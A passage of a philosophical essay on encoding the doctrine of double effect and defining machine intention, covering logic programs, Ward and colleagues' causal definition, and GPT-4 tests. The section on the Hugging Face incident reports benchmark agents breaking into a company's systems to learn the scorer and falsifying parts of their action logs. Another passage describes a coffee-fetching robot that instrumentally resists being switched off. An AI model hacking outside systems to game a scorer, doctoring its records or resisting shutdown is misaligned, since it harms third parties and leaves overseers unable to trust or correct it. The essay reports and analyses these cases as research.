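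The paper gives no separate formula for triple effect. The natural reading is to drop F4 and keep the other conditions, so that a harm may be a means if the agent does not intend it. But pushing a man in front of a trolley failed only F4, so without that condition the program permits it.

Kamm's doctrine does not permit the push, because the push's only purpose is to cause the collision, whereas turning the trolley in the loop also removes a threat.

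The program cannot draw this distinction because it records the agent's goal but not how the agent means to reach it. The push passes F3b because no rule produces an intention about P3. In effect, the program uses the narrow reading of "intend", which covers only an agent's ultimate end. Encoding Kamm's view would require a rule that extends intention to the steps in a plan, and a way to record that an agent acted because something would happen but not in order to bring it about.

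Keeping F4 doesn't help either, because the program then forbids turning the trolley in the loop case, which is the verdict the doctrine of triple effect was supposed to avoid.

### Tracing causes instead

In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) define a means without removing anyone from the scenario. They also use the event calculus, but write their program in answer set programming, where the programmer states facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them.

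A 2007 program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had one label for intentional killings and another for unintentional ones, and the programmer chose the label for each story. For example, the programmer wrote a rule that when a person is pushed onto the track and stops the train, the death is an intentional killing. Berreby and colleagues, who were partly reacting to this program, objected that this builds the moral answer into the description of the case. They wanted to describe the world without any ethics and put the moral rules in a separate layer that could apply to any such description.

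In later work (2016), Pereira and Saptawijaya tested whether a harm was a means by asking what would have happened without it. Berreby and colleagues avoid such questions when they define causes, because a test of this kind is known to miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same result. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but the test would not count it as a cause because the bottle would have broken anyway.

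Their program instead follows the chain of events that actually occurred. An event causes the facts that it starts, and those facts help cause any later event that requires them. One event prevents a second if it breaks a link in a chain that would have led to the second, provided that the other requirements are in place and the second event never happens.

When the agent pushes the man onto the track, the train hits and kills him. The collision stops the train, which prevents it from hitting the five workmen. The program forbids any act that leads to a harmful event which in turn prevents another harmful event, so it forbids the push. Throwing the switch also leads to a fatal collision, on the side track, but the program permits it because the train has already turned away from the five and the collision prevents nothing.

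Berreby and colleagues treat using an event as a means and intending it as the same thing, so one set of rules covers both conditions. The push therefore also fails the condition on intention, which is closer to how most philosophers use the word. However, the program has no separate information about intention, and they leave the doctrine of triple effect to future work.

Of the four rules in the set, one forbids causing a harmful event that produces a good one, and another applies to the push. The other two concern an agent who blocks a good event as a means to something else. These two can never apply, because they require the blocked event to cause or prevent something, and under the program's definitions only events that occur can do that. A program with these definitions can fail to flag an agent who stops food from reaching a beggar because researchers need his body, unless the programmer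 also describes the beggar's death as a harmful event.

The published results contain another small error. When the agent throws the switch, the train next appears on both the side track and the main track. The copy on the main track then disappears, because the program allows only one automatic event at a time and gives priority to the one on the side track. The final answer is still correct, but the mistake shows how easily a description can go wrong, even with one train, two tracks and seven people.

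A deeper problem is that the verdict can depend on how the programmer divides the world into events. An event counts as harmful if it directly violates somebody's right, such as the right to life. Suppose the tactical bomber's bomb causes one explosion that destroys the factory and kills the neighbours. The explosion is then a harmful event that prevents the enemy from making weapons that would kill people, so the program forbids the raid. If the programmer instead treats destroying the factory and destroying the houses as two events, the program permits the raid. This is the closeness problem again, and the programmer has to settle it before running the program.

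The two encodings also measure proportionality differently. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add up all the deaths, while Berreby and colleagues compare one harmful event with one benefit at a time. Under Berreby and colleagues' method, an act that killed six people in six separate accidents to save five from a single crash would pass, since each accident kills only one. Killing two people in one accident to save five from five separate accidents would fail. Killing one person to save one also passes in their program, which requires only that the good be at least equal to the bad, but it fails in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's with the margin of 0.5.

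### The loop in both programs

Neither paper ran the loop case, but their rules are explicit enough to work out the result.

If we delete the statements about the heavy man on the side track from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program, the trolley goes round the loop and kills the others from behind. His death is therefore a means of saving them, and the program forbids turning the trolley. This holds only if the simulation's horizon is long enough. If the simulation ends before the trolley comes round, the others are still alive and the man's death seems to be a side effect.

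In the program by Berreby and colleagues, we need to add that the side track leads back to the main one. The collision with the man then prevents the train from hitting the five. Because one harmful event prevents another, the program forbids turning the train. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program, the programmer would have to decide whether to label the killing intentional, so the result would only reflect the programmer's opinion.

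The two main encodings disagree when a second heavy man stands behind the first and either could stop the trolley alone. The trolley hits the first man and stops. If we delete him, the second man stops it, playing the same part as Billy with his rock, and the others still survive. The deletion test therefore classifies the first man's death as a side effect, and the program permits turning the trolley. If we trace causes instead, the collision with the first man still breaks the chain, so turning the trolley is still forbidden.

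| Case | *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, F1 to F4 | The same without F4 | Berreby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Push | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Loop with one heavy man | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Loop with two heavy men | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The researchers ran the switch and push cases with their full sets of rules, and the other entries follow from those rules. Tracing causes gives the better answer in the last row. It is hard to believe that a bystander who may not use one man to stop a trolley may do so because another potential victim is standing behind him.

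### What a system has to reveal

Programmers can use one of these encodings to build a new machine or to check an existing one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare the second use to software that checks other software for errors. Such a check requires information about the machine's intentions as well as its behaviour and its scores for different outcomes. They imagine two self-driving cars with the same scores and the same available actions, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. If both cars hit the dog, only the one without that intention complies with the doctrine.

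They also deny that one can work out intentions from scores alone. Most people would give winning a million dollars a high score, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. An intention also depends, at least, on how likely the agent thinks success is.

They therefore set a minimum, which they call the gray box requirement. At any time, the checker must be able to find out what the system intends and which actions it treats as forbidden. A complete black box, which shows only its inputs and outputs, cannot meet this requirement. One could ask it to state its intentions, but would then have to trust its answer.

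Thomson's complaint about the patient who needs a kinder doctor also applies to the car that likes killing dogs. The program forbids this car to hit the dog because the car's intention is bad. Hitting the human would presumably fail F2, so the car has no permitted option, even though hitting the dog is plainly better. The verdict makes more sense as a test before anyone sells the car, because a car that intends to kill dogs is also dangerous on an ordinary drive, when it doesn't have to hit anything.

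Intentions are easier to identify in some systems than in others. A STRIPS planner, which is a type of classical planner, searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal. The programmer states the goal, so the checker can treat it as what the system intends. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the system can perform it, and a list of facts that it makes true.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a different definition of a means for such planners. One effect is a means to another if the first is a precondition of an action in the plan and a later action adds the second. This captures the idea that some results in a plan serve to bring about others, but it doesn't require the two actions to be related. Suppose a household robot knocks over a vase, sweeps up the pieces and then brings a patient her medicine. The sweeping requires a broken vase, and the delivery comes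 later, so the broken vase counts as a means to delivering the medicine.

Under the same definition, nothing in a plan with a single action can count as a means, because there is no later action. A robot that pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley would therefore pass, unless the programmer listed the collision as a separate step in its plan.

Systems that only maximize a reward are harder to check. The paper considers partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of agents that must act without seeing the whole state of the world. In the usual form of this model, each state is a single unit, so the checker can't separate a state's good features from its bad ones. The programmer would have to break states into parts, give each part a value and add explicit goals. The paper only sketches these changes, which amount to redesigning the system so that it has something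 the checker can treat as an intention.

### From trolleys to guns

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's encoding cannot handle uncertainty. In their simulations, the trolley certainly hits whoever is in front of it, whereas a drone may have a 30% chance of hitting a bystander. Also, no procedure can decide in every case whether a statement follows from a database written in their logic, so a check may never finish. They hope to reduce this problem by reusing common patterns of proof, as other fields that rely on automated proof do.

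Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, applied the same approach to a proposal for guns that lock themselves when firing would be wrong. In their first simulation, an attacker tries to shoot innocent people. The program treats killing as wrong because it prevents a person from ever reaching her goals, so firing is forbidden unless the doctrine of double effect provides an exception. The program cannot prove that the exception applies, so it locks the gun in less than a second. In the second simulation, the police shoot the attacker, which kills one person and saves four officers. The program takes three seconds to prove that their guns must stay unlocked.

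Bringsjord and colleagues call both simulations "confessedly simple". They don't report how the police shooting met each condition, but the deletion test would permit it for the same reason that it permits the cavers to use dynamite. If there were no attacker, the officers would live. Most people will accept the verdict on the police, but the test gives no basis for judging the cavers differently, since its result does not depend on whether the person in the way is attacking anybody.

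The proposal also has the program check a human's intentions instead of a machine's, so it must determine what the person holding the gun intends. Engineers can redesign a planner to show its goals, but they can't do this with a person. Keeping the gun locked unless the program can prove an exception makes the proposal safer, but it also means that a woman defending herself at home could fire only if the program identified her action as self-defence.

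In all these simulations, researchers described a small scene by hand and decided in advance what would cause what. A gun in a real car park would first have to produce such a description from its sensor data, and most of the errors might come from that step.

Two of the 2015 program's creators have since used answer set programming to judge speech. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) encodes three theories about when a lie is permissible and applies them to Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, Pablo, lies about where his comrade is hiding. In the paper's version, Pablo's first lie protects the comrade. In the second, he says the comrade is in a cemetery, not knowing that this is true, and the lie leads to the comrade's death.

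A theory that judges the expected result permits both lies, while one that judges the actual result permits only the first. The doctrine of double effect is not among the three theories, but the program faces a similar difficulty with intention. It counts a statement as dishonest when the statement conflicts with the speaker's beliefs, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proxy for an intention to deceive. They report that they could adapt the program to two variants of the story by changing its parameters but not its rules. Berreby and colleagues separated the moral rules from the description of the world to allow this kind of reuse.

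## Can a machine's intentions be read from its behaviour?

A program that checks the means condition can look up a planner's goal, because a programmer wrote it down. A system that learned its behaviour from data has no written goal to look up, but an observer may still be able to infer what it intends by changing its circumstances and watching whether it acts differently.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed that outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bennett asked whether each pilot would still fly if the deaths did not happen, whereas this definition depends on whether the agent would still act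 if the outcome were guaranteed without the action.

### The garage fire

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the insurance pays £10,000, the garage is worth £4,000 to him, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire then leaves him £6,000 better off than doing nothing.

If the insurer were certain to pay without a fire, doing nothing would be worth £10,000 and Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed without a fire, doing nothing would still be worth nothing to him and he would still start the fire, so he only foresees the loss of the car.

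The calculation requires a causal model, a set of variables and equations that describes which events depend on which. To guarantee an outcome, we fix the value of its variable, leave its causes unchanged and recalculate everything that depends on it.

The model has to represent what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Although Louis wanted his uncle dead, he did not intend this death, because in his own model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

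The simple definition fails when an agent has more reasons to act than it needs. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 5 to her, and the donation costs her 8, so giving is worth 15 − 8 = 7. If she could help people without giving, keeping her money would be worth 5, which is less than 7, so she would still give. The same is true of the other two benefits, so the simple definition implies that she intended none of the three.

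Ward and colleagues therefore allow several outcomes to be guaranteed together, but only a smallest set that makes the alternative as good. Any two of Alice's three benefits are worth 10, which is more than 7, so each benefit belongs to such a set and she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, which never belongs to a smallest set, so it remains a side effect.

Chance requires another refinement. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal is lost, and the submarines choose a direction at random. If they happen to sail into the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because his signal made no difference. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee an outcome only in particular "settings", meaning particular ways for the chance events to turn out. The central condition becomes:

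$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\Big]$$

An agent following a policy π intended the outcomes Y in the settings W if two conditions hold. First, the agent would expect at least as much value from an alternative policy, π̂, as from π if those outcomes came out as they would have under π. Second, no smaller choice of Y or W would satisfy the first condition.

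### Correcting an earlier definition

Ward and colleagues build on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Under that paper's definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending to affect something from intending a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

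As Ward and colleagues summarise the definition, the intended result must be the best one possible under the agent's policy. This picks out the wrong result when the best one is a matter of luck. Suppose a program recommends videos and scores points when the user watches. It shows addictive videos, which keep the user watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest score, although it cannot make this happen.

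Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only in the case where he falls asleep. Ward and colleagues get the opposite result, because a sleeping user would have added to the score no matter what the program showed. They prove that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

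Under both definitions, the examiner must choose which alternatives to compare with the agent's action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money either way. Two examiners who agree about everything the man believes and wants could therefore list different intentions because they chose different alternatives.

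### A legal notion of intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, wanted definitions that a court could apply without assuming any particular kind of AI. Ward and colleagues list seven requirements from that work:

1. The agent must foresee that its action could cause the result.
2. The result need not be likely. Someone who fires at a distant enemy may intend to hit him even if he will probably miss.
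3. What the agent could foresee, and what it thought would cause what, depend on its own point of view.
4. Intent does not depend on success.
5. An agent that intends a result also intends the steps it must bring about first.
6. An agent can indirectly intend a side effect. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths.
7. An agent intends the result of a future action only if it is committed to that action.

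Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets all of these except the sixth. Their definition covers only direct intent, in which the agent wants the result as an end or as a means.

The fifth requirement connects intention with instrumental goals, the things an agent pursues because they help it reach a further goal. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee. It must get beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off before it has finished. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could leave any of them out of its plan if that step were certain to happen anyway. It therefore intends to stay switched on, even if nobody has given it that as a separate goal.

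A diagram with arrows from causes to effects can rule out some intentions. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values. For example, if no path leads from Alice's car to Bob's payoff, Bob cannot intend to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues prove that the same condition applies to "instrumental control incentives", an earlier formal account of instrumental goals.

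The diagram is more useful for ruling out intentions than for establishing them. If Bob felt bad about destroying the car, an arrow would lead from the car to his payoff, but he still wouldn't intend to destroy the car. The proof in the other direction shows only that, for any diagram with such a path, the outcome would be intended under some choice of equations and probabilities.

### The footbridge, the switch and the loop

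The definition is explicit enough to apply to the trolley cases. Suppose the agent values saving each of the five at 1 and the death of the one man at −1. Pushing the man or pulling the lever is then worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. For each outcome, the table shows what doing nothing would be worth if that outcome were guaranteed. The agent intends the outcome if this value is at least 4.

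| Outcome guaranteed without the agent's action | Footbridge | Switch | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trolley does not hit the five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A trolley hits the man in the same place as if the agent had acted | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| The man dies | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The pusher intends to keep the trolley away from the five. He also intends it to hit the man, because he would have no reason to push if the man were already going to be in its path. But if the man were instead going to die of a heart attack on the bridge, the five would still need rescuing, so he would still have a reason to push. The man's death therefore counts as unintended, and the closeness problem returns.

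A program that forbids only intended deaths would permit the push. To forbid it, the programmer could treat being hit by a trolley as a harm in itself, as FitzPatrick's constitution test suggests, or adopt Quinn's rule about involving people for the agent's own purposes. Under either rule, the program would still permit the switch, because the bystander there does not intend the trolley to hit the workman. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also call the workman's death an unintended side effect, but they say that moral permissibility does not take such effects into account. The doctrine of double effect does take them into account, through its proportionality condition.

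On this model, Kamm is right that the bystander in the loop case does not intend to hit the man. This result is more surprising, because Thomson's question about whether the rescue would work without the man suggests that his body is a means. Guaranteeing that the man is hit on the side track would not help the five if the trolley were still heading straight for them. Guaranteeing that the trolley turns would be enough to save them, since the collision would follow. The collision therefore never belongs to the smallest set of guarantees that makes pulling the lever pointless.

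However, a programmer might write that the five survive whenever the trolley hits the man. The middle figure for the loop would then be 4, and the collision would be intended. The two models differ only in what would happen if the man were hit without the trolley having turned. This never happens in the story, so we could not learn which model is right by watching bystanders pull the lever or leave it alone.

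The doctrine can't solve this problem by counting indirect intent as intent. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, warns that a narrow definition can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. Criminal law guards against this with oblique intent, another name for indirect intent, which covers results that are almost certain to follow from what a person directly intends. It would cover the death of the man on the footbridge, but also the deaths of the workman on the side track and the people living beside the munitions factory, if their deaths were almost certain. A court may want that result, but the doctrine can't accept it without losing the distinction between the two bombers.

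### Testing a system from outside

An observer usually can't look up a learned system's beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. The observer fixes an outcome in the system's environment. If the system then changes its behaviour, and fixing a smaller set of outcomes would not have changed it, the system intended the outcome.

The two definitions provably agree if the system meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it makes the best choice for its goals however the observer changes the environment, and it must prefer one policy to another only when the first is strictly better.

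An observer might test whether a robot intends to deliver a parcel by checking whether it still makes the trip once the parcel has arrived. This test can be wrong in both directions. If the robot doesn't notice that the parcel has arrived, it may make the trip anyway, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it never intended to deliver the parcel. Another robot might stay at the depot only because a "delivered" sticker confuses its camera, and the observer would mistake this malfunction for evidence of an intention to deliver.

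The behavioural definition also covers a great many systems. A thermostat turns off the heating when sunshine has already warmed the room, so by this standard it intends to keep the room warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this breadth and think the definition fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent. The definition does not settle whether intentions of this kind are enough for the doctrine.

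Researchers have applied the behavioural definition of intention to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was later placed directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, would have behaved the same way in the original levels, but it stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. By this definition, the second agent did intend to get the coin.

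Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4 by adding a sentence that guaranteed an outcome:

| Situation | Added information | Change in GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A user with a possible heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | It stops telling the user to call for help and recommends aspirin |
| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stops hinting |
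| The same | The user says "apple" | It keeps hinting at a banana |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | It refuses to translate |

The demonstrations use single conversations, and the paper gives no success rates. The banana test is the most convincing because the "apple" version is a control, showing that GPT-4 did not stop hinting just because the user named a fruit.

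The last row shows how the method can mislead. Taken literally, it implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm because of the new wording. A control could help here too. If GPT-4 also refused when the user named the explosive without claiming to know how to make it, the name would explain the refusal.

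An observer can usually guarantee an outcome for a language model only by telling the model that it has happened, and that sentence may affect the model's behaviour in other ways. Himmelreich's tests of the footbridge case showed that a change of wording alone can reverse a model's answer. A convincing test would therefore need many runs and several phrasings of each guarantee.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

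After a real incident, investigators may have only records to work from. If the system is a language model, these can include its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In another version of the banana test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and its messages followed that plan. But this was an easy case, because the researchers had given GPT-4 the goal and asked for its reasoning.

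A harder case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what they did and why. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with the records of about 1,300 agents, including their chains of thought.

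METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark scored their work, not to steal the answers. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, although METR often found these two motives hard to separate.

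These counts show which reasons the agents wrote down, but not which ones they needed. Like Alice with her donation, an agent with three reasons might have acted even if it had only two of them. To find out, one could give a new agent full details of the scorer and see whether it still attacked. METR could not run such a test on the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had withdrawn.

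The incident contained something like a natural experiment. Before the attack, the agents had already found a way to work out the data that counted as proof of success. If they had wanted only that data, they would have had no reason to continue. They continued because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. This fits METR's conclusion, although some agents may still have wanted worked solutions to copy.

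OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have submitted what they had. A causal model of the real benchmark would therefore make the attack look pointless. As with Louis and his uncle, the agents' behaviour makes sense only in a model of what they believed.

One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its own task. When a search found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Behavioural tests are designed to detect this kind of change, but the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of its budget.

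The written reasons also have weaknesses. METR relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort the motives and did not have time to inspect the results in detail. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had been deliberately misleading.

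Some agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their actions. They did not seem inclined to alter their reasoning, and METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on that reasoning. This makes the reasoning somewhat more credible, but an agent could still omit a reason that mattered or write down one that made no difference.

Suppose METR is right about the main motive. If the agents could have learned how the scorer worked without the attack, they would have had no reason to break in. If someone else had been certain to cause Hugging Face the same expense and disruption, the agents would still have needed the information. So by Ward and colleagues' definition, the agents intended to get into the company's systems but not to cause the expense and disruption. One agent decided not to restart or delete the company's machines because of the ethical risk.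 But Hugging Face could reply that the intrusion into its private systems was itself a harm, and that the agents did intend it.

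## Can a system without clear intentions satisfy the doctrine?

Even a thermostat has intentions under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, but few people would conclude that it can obey a moral principle. Whether a more complicated machine can satisfy the doctrine of double effect depends partly on what "satisfying" it means.

### Choices, plans and reasons

In the least demanding sense, a system satisfies the doctrine if it chooses only acts that someone who follows the doctrine could permissibly choose. For example, a commander could work through every situation a drone might meet and store a permitted action for each. The drone would then have to recognise the situation and look up the action. It would need no goal, plan or concept of harm, because the commander would have already done the reasoning.

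In a stricter sense, satisfying the doctrine requires the system to have its own plan, in which no harm serves as a means. The system must represent a goal, the steps towards it and what each step contributes, and this plan must control what it does. For example, a drone might plan to frighten civilians by killing the children in a hospital, and bomb the military facility next door to do so. A bomber who aimed only to destroy the facility could choose the same raid, so the drone's choice may be acceptable, but its plan is not, because it relies on the children's deaths.

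In the strictest sense, a system satisfies the doctrine only if it refrains from harmful means because they are wrong. A robot whose arms are too weak to push a man off a footbridge does not meet this standard, and neither does one whose software blocks every push. The robot would have to leave the man alone because it recognised that using him in this way would wrong him.

The doctrine is usually read as requiring the agent to have an acceptable plan. On one reading of FitzPatrick's version, it is enough that an acceptable plan exists, so the system only has to make acceptable choices. Neither reading requires even people to have moral reasons for restraint. A pilot who spares a school only because he fears a court martial has not violated the doctrine, although we may think less of him.

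### What an intention does

To find out whether a machine has a plan in the relevant sense, we need an account of what intentions do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that intentions are more than combinations of desires and beliefs. Someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing he can't do both. But it would be irrational for him to intend both, because intentions belong to plans that coordinate what a person does, and he can't carry out a plan that contradicts itself.

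Bratman (1987) developed this idea into a theory in which an intention has three roles, which Kamm later used to test the bystander's intentions in the loop case:

1. It prompts reasoning about means. Someone who intends to spend Sunday in Paris has to work out how to get there.
2. It rules out conflicting plans. He turns down an invitation to lunch in Rome.
3. It guides and corrects action. If his train is cancelled, he looks for another.

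Bratman applied the theory to the two bombers. In a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, the tactical bomber has "worried a lot" about the children he expects to kill, but does not intend to kill them. The three roles help explain why. The terror bomber has to find out when the school is full, can't agree to drop leaflets telling families to leave, and must try again if he misses. The tactical bomber's plan requires none of this, however much he thinks about the deaths.

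Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) turned the roles of intention into a formal specification for artificial agents, including when an agent may drop a goal. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that agents on this account need not intend all the side effects they expect. The doctrine needs a theory of intention that allows this.

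Some of the roles can also be present without the others. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each he steers a missile towards a target, but the games are linked so that he can't hit both. He tries for both anyway, to improve his chances of hitting one. Bratman thinks that if he hits the first target, he hits it intentionally, but that he did not intend to hit that target in particular. If he had, he would also have to intend to hit the other one, knowing that he can't hit both.

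So on Bratman's view, a system can steer towards a result and correct errors along the way without intending that result. This matters for machines because many of them correct their course without ruling out any other plan.

### From thermostats to language-model agents

The table applies Bratman's roles to four kinds of system.

| System | Works out means | Rules out conflicting plans | Guides and corrects action |
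|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, in one fixed way |
| Planner with an explicit goal | Yes | Within a single plan | Only if something monitors the steps |
| Trained driving policy | Not necessarily while driving | Not explicitly | Yes, continuously |
| Language-model agent | Yes, often in writing | Sometimes | Yes, if it receives feedback |

If one thermostat heats a room to 22 degrees and another cools it to 18, the heater and the air conditioner will work against each other all day because neither thermostat detects the conflict.

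A planner searches for steps that lead to its goal and rejects any step that would undo something a later step needs. But a planner that starts afresh with each task will not check a new plan against earlier ones. It may also produce a list of actions and stop, so another program has to detect obstacles such as a locked door. Belief-desire-intention agents, which engineers modelled on Bratman's theory, fill some of these gaps. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that an agent with intentions uses the commitments it has already made to filter its later options.

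A trained driving policy, such as a neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking, may have no such commitments. Training has shaped its responses, so it may not need to compare ways of reaching a goal while it drives. If it pulls out as if to overtake a lorry and then pulls back, it may be responding to a new image rather than giving up a plan.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines intention for systems of this kind by analogy with belief-desire-intention agents. It also reports that a leading textbook calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". Engineers can instead add an explicit record of intentions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a driving framework in which agents share their intentions and a language model resolves conflicts between them. A checker can read such a record, but it is useful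 only if the recorded intentions control the driving.

Language-model agents often reason about means. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a user asking an agent to buy a cinema ticket. Without further instructions, it might look up showtimes, read reviews, consider what the user has liked before and make the purchase.

But such an agent's commitments may not last. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that new context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An agent that planned to leave a database alone might delete it after reading a page that describes the session as a drill.

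We also can't simply ask the agent what it intends, because models' reports about themselves are weak evidence of their internal states, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A better check would be to edit one step of the stored plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the plan at least partly controls the behaviour, and we can apply the means condition to the plan.

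Chai and Railton describe agency more broadly, using seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning, and acting without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A robot vacuum that maps a room and checks for dust has more, and a driverless car has more still. The roles Bratman gives intentions belong mainly to planning and self-monitoring, so a system could be a fairly capable agent by Chai and Railton's standard and still have few intentions in Bratman's sense.

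### Is it enough to play the role?

Functionalists think that a state is a belief, a desire or an intention because of what it does in the system, whatever the system is made of. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. By these definitions, many AI systems have both. One objection is that a system's outputs may not reflect stable internal states. Whether they do is largely an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems.

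*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because it ties mental states more closely to how human minds work, and these agents differ greatly from us internally. Even if language agents have beliefs and desires, on Bratman's view they would also need commitments to have intentions.

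A useful description of a machine's intentions may be enough for the means condition even if, as critics can also object, it is only a way of describing a mechanism. If an engineer can correctly predict from "the drone intends to kill the children" that the drone will follow them when they leave the hospital, the engineer has good reason to stop it, whether or not the description is literally true.

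Other philosophers require more than useful predictions before attributing intentions to a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It considers a theory on which a model's words refer to things in the world because the model relies on a mapping between its internal states and those things. Even if the theory is right, the model may not use the mapping intentionally. A drone's program could contain a symbol that refers to a hospital without the drone intending anything about the hospital.

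Some people would also require consciousness. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that current AI agents have experiences, but they point out that we already hold corporations to laws and norms, although a corporation has no unified mind or moral emotions of its own. They think it is enough that corporations can pursue goals, follow or break norms, and respond to incentives.

Comparing machines to companies supports applying the means condition to a machine's plan, because a company's plan can rely on harming someone even if no employee intends the whole plan. The comparison gives less support to the idea that machines can refrain from harm for moral reasons, because a company employs people who can see that a plan is wrong and object to it, while a drone flying alone has nobody on board to do so.

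### The Moral Room

In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that people outside take her for a fluent speaker. The philosopher Linda Eggert discusses a version, adapted from Mahi Hardalupas, in which the rulebook produces moral decisions. The person in this Moral Room might correctly reject every plan that uses a civilian's death as a means, without understanding why those plans are wrong.

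Eggert argues that a machine which acts as though it had duties is not complying with them. To comply, an agent must deliberately do what morality requires and be aware of the alternatives it is rejecting. This takes what she calls moral receptiveness, which is the ability to perceive the moral features of a situation and to reason about them even in unfamiliar cases, along with the desire to get the decision right. She thinks some decisions should be difficult. Someone troubled by a trolley case is responding appropriately to the fact that a person will die whatever they do.

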